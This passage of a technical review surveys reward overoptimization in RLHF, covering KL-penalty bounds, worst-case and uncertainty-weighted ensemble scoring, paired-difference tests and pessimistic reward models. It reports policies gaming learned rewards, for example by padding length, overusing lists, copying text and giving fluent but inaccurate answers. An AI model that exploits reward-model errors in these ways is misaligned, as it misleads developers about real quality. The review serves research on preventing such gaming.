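Training with a KL penalty also protects against a set of rewards, though nobody has to write the set down. Let r be the learned reward for answers to one prompt, and let Δ(y) be the amount by which it overrates answer y, so that the true reward is r − Δ. A standard inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan gives

E_π[Δ] ≤ β·KL(π ‖ π₀) + β·log E_π₀[e^(Δ/β)]

Count an error Δ as plausible if E_π₀[e^(Δ/β)] ≤ 1. This allows larger errors on rarer answers. If the baseline gives an answer with probability p, the reward can overrate it by at most β·log(1/p) points, which is 0.69 points for a one-in-a-thousand answer when β = 0.1. For every plausible error, the last term is zero or negative, so

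E_π[r − Δ] ≥ E_π[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

The right-hand side is the training objective. At the start of training the penalty is zero and the objective equals E_π₀[r]. If training doesn't lower it, then for every plausible error

E_π[r − Δ] ≥ E_π₀[r]

This differs from the requirement because only the new policy's score includes the correction for errors. Improvement under every plausible reward would need E_π₀[r − Δ] on the right. That is never lower than E_π₀[r] and usually higher, because the condition on Δ makes the average of Δ over the baseline's answers zero or negative.

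Suppose the baseline gives two answers equally often, r scores them 1 and 0, and β = 1. The best policy under the penalty gives the first answer 73% of the time. One plausible error changes the scores to 0.53 and 0.92. The new policy then averages 0.63, which is above the baseline's average of 0.5 under r, as guaranteed. But the baseline averages 0.72 under the changed scores, so if those are the true rewards, training has made the policy worse by 0.09.

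The requirement can't be used with this set, because only the baseline meets it. Any other policy gives some answer less often than the baseline does, and the set contains rewards that score that answer arbitrarily highly. Under those rewards, the other policy scores lower than the baseline.

A limit on the spread of the errors does give a guarantee of improvement. If the errors on the baseline's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the same inequality implies that

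true gain ≥ gain in r − s·√(2·KL(π ‖ π₀))

At a divergence of 0.5, the learned reward must rise by more than s to guarantee a true improvement. Normality is a strong assumption. If the reward model overrates a few answers by 50 points and the baseline gives them only once in a million times, a test on the baseline's answers would almost certainly miss them, but training could make them common.

### Comparing both policies in the same scenario

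The KL guarantee falls short because it evaluates the two policies under different rewards. Petrik and colleagues show how much can be lost through a similar mismatch when the rewards are known but how the world responds to actions is not. Their plausible set contains every model of the world whose transition probabilities are close enough to the estimated ones, and the allowed distance shrinks as more data are collected.

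In one example, the baseline makes a poor choice in a well-understood state and the best choice in a poorly understood one. A new policy corrects the poor choice and gains one point. Both policies then pass through the poorly understood state, which adds a large reward in one scenario and a large loss in the other. The new policy ends with 11 or −9, and the baseline with 10 or −10.

The new policy is one point better in each scenario, so it meets the requirement. The more conservative test described earlier compares the new policy's worst result, −9, with the baseline's best, 10, so the new policy fails it. Any policy that passes the conservative test also meets the requirement, since its reward in every scenario is at least its worst and the baseline's is at most its best. The reverse doesn't hold, as this example shows. With enough shared uncertainty, the new policy could fail the conservative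 test by any margin and still be one point better in every scenario.

Comparing policies in the same scenario takes more computation when the dynamics are uncertain. Petrik and colleagues prove that even finding the scenario that minimizes a given policy's gain over the baseline is NP-hard, because a single scenario must lower that policy's reward relative to the baseline's across all future states.

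The practical method treats the effects of the baseline's own actions as known, which is reasonable when most of the data come from running the baseline. The baseline's reward is then the same in every scenario, so ordinary max-min finds the policy in polynomial time. If the baseline's effects are in fact uncertain, the strict guarantee no longer follows. In a simulation of customers using a website, this method did much better than the alternatives when data were scarce. It kept the baseline's actions where the model was poor and changed them elsewhere. Treating the estimated model as correct sometimes produced a policy much worse than the baseline.

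### When the true reward is outside the set

The guarantees based on features, preferences and angles all assume that the true reward is in the plausible set. If the true reward differs from some allowed weighting of the features by at most ε in every state, Syed and Schapire's feature-based guarantee weakens by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is 2 points on a scale where the total reward can't exceed 100.

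An omitted feature can cause a much larger error. A rubric resembles a feature list with known signs, because each criterion describes something that makes an answer better. Yet the rubric-trained models that Mahmoud and colleagues studied became less factually correct while meeting more criteria, and no weighting of those criteria would have revealed the decline.

Karwowski and colleagues warn that choosing too small a θ for the angle-based set may, in the worst case, allow as much overoptimization as training without their rule. A larger θ makes that less likely but permits fewer steps, and at 90° the only safe steps point exactly along the proxy.

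FREEHAND's guarantee fails if the true reward isn't in the chosen class or if annotators' choices don't reflect it. More comparisons can't correct a consistent bias in the annotators. Suppose that in the earlier example, 73 of the 100 annotators preferred the second answer because it agreed with a mistake in the question, but the designers would score it a point lower than the first. The plausible set puts the second answer ahead by 0.56 to 1.46 points, so it excludes the true reward. With 10,000 comparisons and the same 73% share, the range narrows to between 0.95 and 1.04. Every reward in the set would still score the mistaken answer higher, so a policy that gave it more often than the baseline does would count as an improvement.

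## Worst-case scoring with reward model ensembles in language model training

When developers fit five reward models to the same comparisons, they get a small set of plausible reward models. Training a language model requires a single score for each answer to determine which answers to make more probable, so most researchers have combined the reward models' scores into one number instead of requiring improvement under each reward model.

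### Three ways to combine the scores

For an ensemble with members r₁ to r_K, the usual rules are the mean score, worst-case optimization (WCO) and uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO):

mean(x, y) = (1/K) Σᵢ rᵢ(x, y)

WCO(x, y) = minᵢ rᵢ(x, y)

UWO(x, y) = mean(x, y) − λ·variance(x, y)

The variance is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. The table applies the rules to invented scores for four answers to one prompt, with λ = 0.5. The reference policy always gives answer A.

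| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | WCO | UWO | Smallest gain over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −2 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 1 | −2 | −6 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Training on the mean favours C, which two members score highly and the third scores six points below A. WCO and UWO both favour B, because its scores are similar across members. D is the only answer that scores higher than A under every member, but none of the three rules ranks it first.

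### What a higher worst-case score implies

Replacing A with B raises the WCO score from 1 to 5, but it lowers the score by two points under models 1 and 3. A higher average of the per-answer minimums therefore doesn't imply improvement under every reward model in the ensemble.

Coste and colleagues argue that WCO helps prevent overoptimization as long as at least one ensemble member does not overestimate the true reward. If this condition holds for every answer, the WCO score never exceeds the true reward, so a policy's average WCO score is a lower bound on its expected true reward. But that bound can rise while the true reward falls. If model 1 matches the true reward exactly, the condition holds for every answer, yet moving from A to B raises the WCO score from 1 to 5 and lowers the true reward from 7 to 5.

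The problem arises because WCO, like max-min, compares scores from different models. Adding six points to all of model 2's scores would change the WCO scores of A, B, C and D to 7, 5, 1 and 8, and training would favour D.

A floor still proves an improvement if it is at least the highest expected reward that any member gives the reference policy, as in the conservative test described earlier. Here that would require a floor of 7, which no answer reaches with the original scores.

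### A test on paired answers

Developers can avoid the problem by subtracting before they take the minimum. For each test prompt x, they sample an answer y from the new policy and an answer y₀ from the reference policy, and score both with every member. The new policy passes if

E[minᵢ (rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, y₀))] ≥ 0

The smallest difference in a pair can't be larger than any one member's difference. Averaging over pairs gives, for every member i,

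E[minⱼ (rⱼ(x, y) − rⱼ(x, y₀))] ≤ J_{rᵢ}(π) − J_{rᵢ}(π₀) = G_{rᵢ}(π)

If the left side is non-negative, every member's gain is too. In the table, B fails with −2, C fails with −6 and D passes with 1. The two responses in each pair share a prompt, so the members' arbitrary constants cancel.

The test is stricter than the requirement. In the earlier three-answer example, the even mixture of a and c gained one point under both models, but the smallest difference is −4 for each answer, so the mixture fails. Even the reference policy can fail when compared with itself. Suppose it gives two answers equally often, model 1 scores them 1 and 0, and model 2 scores them 0 and 1. Two independent samples differ half the time, and when they do, the smallest difference is −1, so the average is −0.5. A new policy would need to add half a point to every score to pass.

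Developers can reduce this penalty by sampling several answers from each policy and pairing similar ones. This is valid because the proof requires only that the new answers follow the new policy's distribution and the reference answers follow the reference policy's. Developers can also subtract each reward model's average score over several reference answers to the prompt from its score for the new answer, which is never stricter on average than pairing the new answer with one random reference answer.

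With 1,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts, the standard error is about 0.06 points. An average of at least 0.10 points is evidence, at roughly 95% confidence, that the policy improves on the baseline under every reward model in the ensemble. The answers must be newly generated, because training may already have exploited chance features of the old ones.

Developers who have all these scores could also average each member's differences separately, which tests the requirement itself and rejects fewer policies. But the stricter paired test gives developers a score for each answer that they can train on directly. It also protects against a true reward that matches different members on different prompts. In the earlier example with medical and programming questions, a gain on one topic offset a loss on the other under each model. The paired test rejects that policy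 because the smallest difference is negative on average for both topics.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also subtracts a baseline from each reward before taking the minimum. It trains an ensemble of policies directly on comparisons, and each policy implies a reward for an answer through how much more probable it makes that answer. The method computes each policy's baseline from recorded answers to the same prompt.

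### Coste and colleagues' experiments

The main evidence for WCO and UWO comes from experiments with a gold reward model. Coste and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter policy from the open Pythia family on 10,000 example answers. The policy then wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model marked which was better. The gold model came from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions and human preferences. In half of the settings, the researchers then reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between annotators.

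The five members differed only in their random seed. Most experiments used members with 44 million parameters, and others used 7 million or 1.3 billion. The trained models predicted between 60% and 75% of held-out choices correctly. In one set of best-of-n runs, optimizing against the member with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while optimizing against members with lower losses did, so developers couldn't have used validation loss to pick the safest member.

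Best-of-n sampling went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4. Generating and scoring that many answers for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. With accurate labels, all three ensemble rules had final gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average for single members. With 25% label noise, the gain was up to about 75%, although the paper's abstract puts the largest gain at 70%. WCO and UWO showed no overoptimization in either case, but training on the mean did with noisy labels.

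For reinforcement learning, the researchers ran 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. Without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it without visibly lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, this took a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. With noisy labels, the mean did best at a coefficient of 0.1, which was still larger than WCO and UWO required.

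In best-of-n, most of the benefit seems to come from using several models rather than from the rule for combining them. Coste and colleagues compared each method's gold scores with those of single members, prompt by prompt. With 44-million-parameter members and noisy labels, the mean won 57.8% of these comparisons, WCO 58.3% and UWO 58.2%. The rule mattered more in reinforcement learning. With the smallest members, the mean won 50.8%, WCO 57.9% and UWO 59.0%, with standard deviations of about 3.5 points. With the largest, the mean won 56.2% and UWO 63.1%.

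*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for the success of plain averaging. It bounds the loss from training on the wrong reward by the distance between that reward and the true one, measured on the starting model's answers, and shows that averaging reward models reduces this distance. If five reward models make independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.45. If half of the variance is shared by all five, the standard deviation is 0.77, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.71.

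UWO's penalty on ensemble variance kept the policy among answers on which the members agreed. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean reward, but only about 20% under UWO with λ = 0.1. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little. The benefits also held with 35% label noise. In a run of 10,000 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.01, the ensemble methods stayed near their best gold scores. The researchers concluded that early stopping was unnecessary, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one data set and one small policy.

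Although it's only one example, a sample prompt shows that an answer can look much better without being more accurate. The prompt asked for the closest airport to Seattle, which is about 14 miles away. The policy trained on a single reward model repeatedly called the airport "a major hub" and said it was 10 miles away. The WCO and UWO policies repeated themselves less, but placed the same airport 43 and 70 miles away.

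### What the gold model leaves untested

In these experiments, the gold model labelled the training data and also scored the results. If it scored fluent false answers above awkward true ones, the ensemble members would learn to do the same, and a policy that gave fluent false answers would get a high final score.

Random label noise doesn't imitate a bias that most annotators share. With a quarter of the labels reversed at random, the answer that the gold model prefers still wins three-quarters of its comparisons on average. More data would therefore bring the ensemble members closer to the gold ranking, but it can't correct a shared bias.

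The gold score also can't show whether a policy improved under each reward model in the ensemble. That would have required comparing the trained and starting policies under each of the five models separately. The results show that WCO and UWO reduced one kind of overoptimization, but they don't establish that the resulting policies met the requirement.

### Later tests

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested four-member ensembles on a larger policy, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. Their gold model had 8 billion parameters, and their reward models had between 774 million and 2.7 billion. The policy still overoptimized under both WCO and UWO. Their comparison treats the KL penalty as a separate method, so the ensemble runs may not have used one. If they didn't, the result agrees with the earlier finding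 that conservative scoring alone doesn't eliminate overoptimization.

Dai and colleagues also measured where reward models fail. They paired answers produced during training with the starting model's answers to the same prompts and checked whether the reward model and the gold model gave the same answer the higher score. When the answers used only wording that the reward model's training data supported, the two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs. For other answers, agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above chance. The paired-difference test relies on these comparisons, so its inputs become less reliable as the policy moves away from wording that the training data supports.

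Their alternative, behavior-supported policy optimization, estimates which next words are plausible given the reward model's training data and assigns a very low value to any others. It kept gold scores rising in all three settings. The evidence comes from the method's own developers and again relies on a gold model, but the method doesn't need reward models to disagree about an answer to identify it as unfamiliar.

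Coste and colleagues had left open whether ensembles would help when developers keep retraining the reward model on new answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied this process with reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. Averaging the models' scores did not significantly improve on using the latest reward model alone, and the different ways of combining models performed similarly. Larger reward models did better throughout, with some of the largest gains under WCO. The paper suggests choosing a combination rule by how much computation it needs.

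Researchers now often use these rules as baselines for other methods. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained five reward models from different pretrained models instead of changing only the seed. Its main comparison included the mean and UWO, and it used WCO as an extra check. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps the structure of UWO for best-of-n sampling. It subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each answer's reward and returns the highest-scoring answer.

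### One formula behind the rules

To derive the single formula mentioned earlier, which links the mean, WCO and UWO, Hahami and colleagues imagine an opponent who gives weights Q to the possible scores of an answer in order to make it look bad. The opponent starts from the weights p, which are equal across the members of an ensemble, and pays a cost of β for each unit of KL divergence from them. The answer's score is then

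r̃ = min_Q {E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p)} = −β·log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

The opponent does best by weighting each member in proportion to e^(−rᵢ/β), which gives the lowest scores the most weight. As β grows, the penalty for changing the weights increases and r̃ approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the opponent can put all the weight on the lowest score, which gives WCO.

For values in between, the formula expands into a series:

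r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Here μ is the mean, σ² the variance and κ₃ a measure of how lopsided the scores are. If the scores follow a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero and r̃ is exactly UWO with λ = 1/(2β). Otherwise, UWO approximates r̃.

Answer C in the table, with scores of 10, 10 and 1, shows how poor the approximation can be. At β = 1, the exact formula gives about 2.1, while UWO gives −2, three points below the lowest member's score. At β = 10, the two nearly agree, at about 6.0 and 6.1. Hahami and colleagues warn about this failure and point out that no weighting of the members could produce a score below all of theirs. It happens when the members' scores fall into separate groups, as they might when one member penalizes a flaw that the others miss.

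The variance is hard to estimate from a small ensemble. For normally distributed scores, its relative error is √(2/(K − 1)), which is about 71% for five members. If the correct penalty for an answer is 1 point, estimates between 0.3 and 1.7 would be common. Reducing the error to 20% would take 51 members. Training could also favour answers on which the five members happen to agree, just as it favours answers whose reward happens to be too high. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the UWO form as the default for small ensembles, because the later terms in the series are even harder to estimate.

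The derivation also doesn't settle how cautious to be. For simplicity, the paper uses the same β for the opponent's penalty and the policy's KL penalty, though it notes that the two play distinct roles and needn't be equal. With K ensemble members, r̃ exceeds the lowest score by at most β·log K. At the KL coefficient of 0.01 that worked in the PPO experiments, this is 0.016 points for five members, so the exact formula would be almost identical to WCO. The matching UWO penalty would be λ = 50, compared with the 0.5 that Coste and colleagues favoured.

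Uncertainty doesn't imply caution by itself, either. Hahami and colleagues show that another standard derivation, which treats a high reward as evidence that an answer is optimal and averages over the uncertainty, gives

β·log E_p[e^(r/β)]

This score is at least the mean, so disagreement raises an answer's score. Which of the two signs to use depends on whether designers fear that training will exploit errors. The paper presents the theory and an illustration but no training experiment comparing the two signs.

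Developers could apply the same formula to the differences in the paired test. If the average result is non-negative, the loss under any member is at most β·log K, or 0.16 points for five members at β = 0.1. The formula allows this small loss, but it would make the training signal change smoothly instead of jumping from one member to another.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models need about five times the memory of one. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave one language model three output layers, each producing its own score, and trained policies on the lowest score. With a policy and reward models of 1.3 billion parameters and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, policies trained this way reached a gold score similar to that of policies trained with three separate reward models. The shared model also needed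 one pass through the training data instead of three. They used three members because they read earlier work as finding no gain from a fourth, but Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gain from adding one.

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) cautions that sharing everything except the last layer may considerably limit how much the ensemble members differ. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights for each member. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found that members built this way gave unsatisfactory estimates of uncertainty, which it attributes to their similarity. It therefore added a training term that pushes their weights apart.

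*RewardUQ* (2026) puts several of these designs in a common framework, including one that gets different scores from a single model by randomly switching off parts of its final representation. Different weights or random masks don't guarantee different errors, because ensemble members that share a pretrained model can all misinterpret a question in the same way.

Weight averaging merges the ensemble members into one model by averaging their parameters. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. In the iterated experiments, weight averaging differed noticeably from the other methods only at intermediate KL divergences. Because the merged model gives only one score, developers must keep the original models if they want to calculate a minimum or variance, or check for improvement under each member.

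### Training one pessimistic reward model

A finite ensemble contains only the errors that its members happen to make. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, search for unfavourable rewards deliberately. Their method, PET, trains a reward model to solve

min_r max_π [J_r(π) − J_r(π_ref) + c·L(r)]

Here L(r) measures how badly the reward model predicts the recorded choices, and c sets the weight of that error. The reference policy is π_ref, and π is a best-of-n policy. In each round, π samples n answers and picks the one that the current reward model scores highest. An update then lowers the scores of the picked answers relative to the reference policy's answers, unless that would contradict the recorded choices too much. The method takes the same approach as FREEHAND, described earlier, which looks for the smallest gain over a reference among rewards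 that fit the data.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of online posts, using 1-billion-parameter Pythia models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared the results with summaries that people had written. For best-of-64 sampling, the share of comparisons that the policy won rose from 32.0% with the ordinary reward model to 39.2% after PET. The reinforcement-learning results were more striking:

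| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, training collapsed with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one. The policy trained with the pessimistic model moved very far from its starting point and still produced good summaries, so distance alone was a poor measure of danger. But the best PET result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary method with its usual penalty. On the same task, PET without a penalty won between 50.1% and 72.0% of direct comparisons with each of six alternatives.

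In a second experiment, the task was to write positive continuations of film reviews. The same classifier supplied the preference labels and the final evaluation. PET scored 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. As with a gold model, this evaluation couldn't reveal errors in how the classifier judged whether a review was positive.

If the true reward belongs to the class of reward functions considered, the paper's guarantee bounds how far the best-of-n policy selected by the final reward model can fall behind any other best-of-n policy that the data cover. The guarantee doesn't extend to the reinforcement-learning policies in the table, because PET fixes the reward model before that training starts and doesn't update it as the policy changes. A gain under this one reward model also doesn't establish a gain under the other rewards that fit the comparisons,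 so developers who want that assurance would still have to test for it.

### Use by developers

None of the works discussed here reports using WCO to train a deployed language model. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) comes closest to describing practical use, with a system that ranks lists of items for users. The system trains several reward models on different parts of a stream of user data, then scores each candidate list by the mean of the models' scores minus a multiple of their standard deviation. This rule is related to UWO but does not score by the worst case.

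The system's developers acknowledge that the ensemble doesn't correct any bias its models share. They also compared the ensemble with a single reward model, but the two versions differed in more than the penalty for disagreement, so the results don't show how much of the benefit, if any, came from that penalty.

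## Whether disagreement between reward models reveals their errors

Requiring improvement under every reward model doesn't protect against an error that all the models share. Neither do WCO and UWO, which score an answer below the models' mean only when the models disagree about it.

### Shared and individual error

A member's score for an answer has four parts:

r_i(x, y) = r\*(x, y) + b_i(x) + c(x, y) + u_i(x, y)

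Here r\* is the true reward, b_i is a constant that can differ between members and prompts, c is the error that all members share, and u_i is the individual error, which differs between members. Afrin and Shihab (2026) use a split of this kind in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* to work out which errors averaging removes and which ones disagreement measures.

Centring the scores, as described earlier, removes the constants, which would otherwise count as disagreement. The mean score of K members is then

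r\* + c + ū

where ū is the average of the individual errors. Subtracting this mean from member i's score leaves u_i − ū, so the variance of the members' scores, which UWO uses to measure disagreement, is

(1/K) Σᵢ (u_i − ū)²

The shared error has dropped out of the disagreement, but all of it remains in the mean.

Suppose that, across the answers to a prompt, c has variance C, each u_i has variance U, and all these errors are independent. The error of the mean score then has variance C + U/K, and the expected disagreement is (1 − 1/K)·U. The table compares two five-member ensembles. Each member has a total error variance of 1, so all members are equally accurate on their own.

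| | Mostly shared error | Mostly individual error |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of shared error, C | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Variance of individual error, U | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Error variance of the mean score | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Effective number of members | 1.1 | 3.6 |

The reward models in the first ensemble disagree one-ninth as much as those in the second, but the error variance of the first ensemble's mean score is more than three times as large.

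The last row gives the number of members with independent errors whose mean would be equally accurate. If ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors, this effective number is

K / (1 + (K − 1)·ρ)

Here ρ is the fraction of the error variance that members share, which is 0.9 for the first ensemble and 0.1 for the second. As developers add members, the effective number of independent members approaches 1/ρ, so it can never exceed about 1.1 for the first ensemble or 10 for the second.

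### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Low disagreement can mean that the members are all accurate or that they are all wrong in the same way. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish these cases. Take any function h(x, y), add it to the true reward and subtract it from every member's error:

(r\* + h) + (c − h) + u_i = r\* + c + u_i

Every score stays the same, and so does everything developers can calculate from the scores, including the mean, the minimum, the disagreement and a new policy's gain under each member. Afrin and Shihab require h to average zero over the answers to each prompt, but only to keep their convention that errors average zero.

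For example, suppose every reward model in the ensemble scores an answer written as a list 2 points above the same answer in prose. If readers also find the list 2 points better, the models' shared error is zero. If readers find it 1 point worse, the shared error is 3 points. The models' scores are the same in both cases, and a policy that writes more lists meets the requirement in both, but it improves the true reward only in the first.

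Developers therefore need either information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise. The annotators' comparisons come from outside the ensemble, but the reward models have already been trained on them, and the comparisons provide little information about answers unlike those the annotators saw.

### What the minimum and the requirement remove

Taking the minimum doesn't help with shared error, because c is the same in every score:

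minᵢ r_i = r\* + c + minᵢ u_i

Suppose five ensemble members all overrate an answer by 2 points, and each also has an independent, normally distributed individual error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The lowest of the five individual errors is on average 1.16 standard deviations below zero, so using the minimum score takes off about 0.58 points. It takes the same amount off a competing answer with the same spread, so the overrated answer keeps its full 2-point advantage. UWO has the same limitation because its penalty also depends only on the individual errors.

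Taking the minimum score across the reward models helps when they disagree more about overrated answers than about good ones. When they disagree equally about all answers, the minimum is a noisier score than the mean. With five models, the noise from their individual errors has a standard deviation of 0.67 times that of a single model's individual error in the minimum, and 0.45 times in the mean.

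The gain of a new policy under each member splits in the same way:

G_{r_i}(π) = G_{r\*}(π) + G_c(π) + G_{u_i}(π)

Suppose the policy meets the requirement, and the individual error of at least one member does not favour it, so that G_{u_i}(π) ≤ 0 for that member. Then

G_{r\*}(π) ≥ −G_c(π)

The guarantee no longer includes the reward models' individual errors, but their shared error remains as the error term discussed earlier. If five models' individual errors were independent and equally likely to favour the new policy or the baseline, all five would favour the new policy about 3% of the time. Training makes this more likely because it selects for answers that the models overrate.

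Afrin and Shihab also bound how much such a search can exploit. Let v be the error variance of the mean score, and suppose the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. If developers pick the highest-scoring of n answers, its score overstates its true reward on average by at most

√(2·v·ln n)

For n = 64, the limit is 2.88 points with a single member from the table. With five members, it falls to 1.53 points when most of the error is individual, but only to 2.77 when most of it is shared.

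### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the source of an ensemble's variety matters. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering users helpfully, and writing summaries consistent with a news article.

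On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models were almost equally accurate, at 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They diverged when choosing among new answers. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score rose by 2.21 points according to that model, 1.96 according to models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 according to models with different pretraining. Two models with different pretraining picked the same summary 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two with the same pretraining.

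The researchers grouped these models into ensembles of five and compared each selected answer with one from the starting policy. They used a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble members, to judge which answer was better. The table shows how often the selected answers won when the ensemble members had 3 billion parameters each.

| Ensemble | Rule | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
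|---|---|---|---|
| Different pretraining | Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining | Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Different fine-tuning only | Mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different fine-tuning only | Minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Single reward model | – | 85.3% | 77.9% |

The minimum was generally worse than the mean. It did better only with the smallest members on Reddit summaries, where its win rate in the pretraining ensemble was 72.7%, against 72.1% for the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem at that scale. Hahami and colleagues argue that the minimum does poorly when ensembles are small or correlated, because it discards every score except the lowest. That explanation only partly fits these results. Every ensemble had five members, but with the two larger sizes on Reddit summaries, the minimum fell further behind the mean in the pretraining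 ensembles, which were more varied.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test of the ensembles. When the researchers reduced the KL penalty's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.025 on the assistant task with the smallest ensemble members, the evaluator's average score fell from 1.43 to −0.35 for policies trained on a single reward model and from 1.50 to 0.04 for those trained on the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble. With a pretraining ensemble, it fell only from 1.51 to 1.22.

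The T5 evaluator could share the ensemble members' errors because it was trained on the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used a second evaluator, a prompted PaLM 2 model that was not trained on those comparisons. It also rated ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning than the T5 evaluator's did.

### Exploits that every member rewarded

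Pretraining ensembles still do not prevent some exploits. In the assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning, the policies trained individually on three of the five members gave lists in about half their answers, as did the policy trained on the ensemble's mean.

Training doubled the length of Reddit summaries and of the longest passage they copied from the post. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but these increases went far beyond anything in the preference data. In the factual-consistency task, the policies learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make errors. Ensembles helped little there, and Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every member rewarded the same simple strategy.

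They attribute these failures to how reward models extrapolate. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, but they underestimate it far from the training data. Suppose an ensemble's five members add 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1 points per 100 words, but length stops improving answers after the first 100 words. At 1,100 words, the members overrate an answer by 9 to 11 points. They disagree by 2 points, but the lowest score is still 9 points too high. With λ = 0.5, UWO subtracts only 0.25 points from the average score, which is 10 points too high.

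### How well disagreement predicted error

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) had already tested whether disagreement between an ensemble's members identifies the comparisons that the ensemble gets wrong. They fine-tuned every member from the same pretrained model but gave each a new random output layer and a different random half of the training comparisons. The models again judged summaries of Reddit posts.

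Their first test used disagreement to choose training data. The algorithm could select 4,096 of about 93,000 comparisons for human labelling. Labelling the most disputed comparisons did not improve accuracy faster than labelling random ones, as it should have if members disagree where they have most to learn. Earlier work using a similar method had found a benefit in about three-quarters of tasks involving simulated robots and Atari games.

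The choice of labels might have failed for other reasons, so Gleave and Irving also measured the link between disagreement and error directly. They trained a model on all the human comparisons, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities. For each new comparison, they measured how far the ensemble's prediction was from the truth and how much its members disagreed.

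The rank correlation between the reward models' disagreement and their error was at most 0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variance. If the two followed a bivariate normal distribution, checking the tenth of comparisons with the most disagreement would find only about a quarter of the tenth with the largest errors. The correlation rose from 0.25 with three ensemble members to 0.36 with 42, and Gleave and Irving speculate that thousands might be enough. Adding members improves the estimate of how much their individual errors vary, but it can't reveal an error they all share.

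The ensemble's probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated. When it gave one summary a 70% chance of being preferred, annotators preferred that summary about 70% of the time. These probabilities mostly reflect how often annotators disagree with each other, so good calibration doesn't show that the ensemble can detect its own errors.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. They acknowledge studying only one task and one way of estimating uncertainty. The test also ignored any errors in the model that supplied the ground truth, and no policy had been trained to exploit the ensemble. Both omissions probably make disagreement look more useful than it would be during training.

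### Correlated errors in newer models

When prompted language models serve as judges, an ensemble can combine models from different companies. To test whether such models make different mistakes, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

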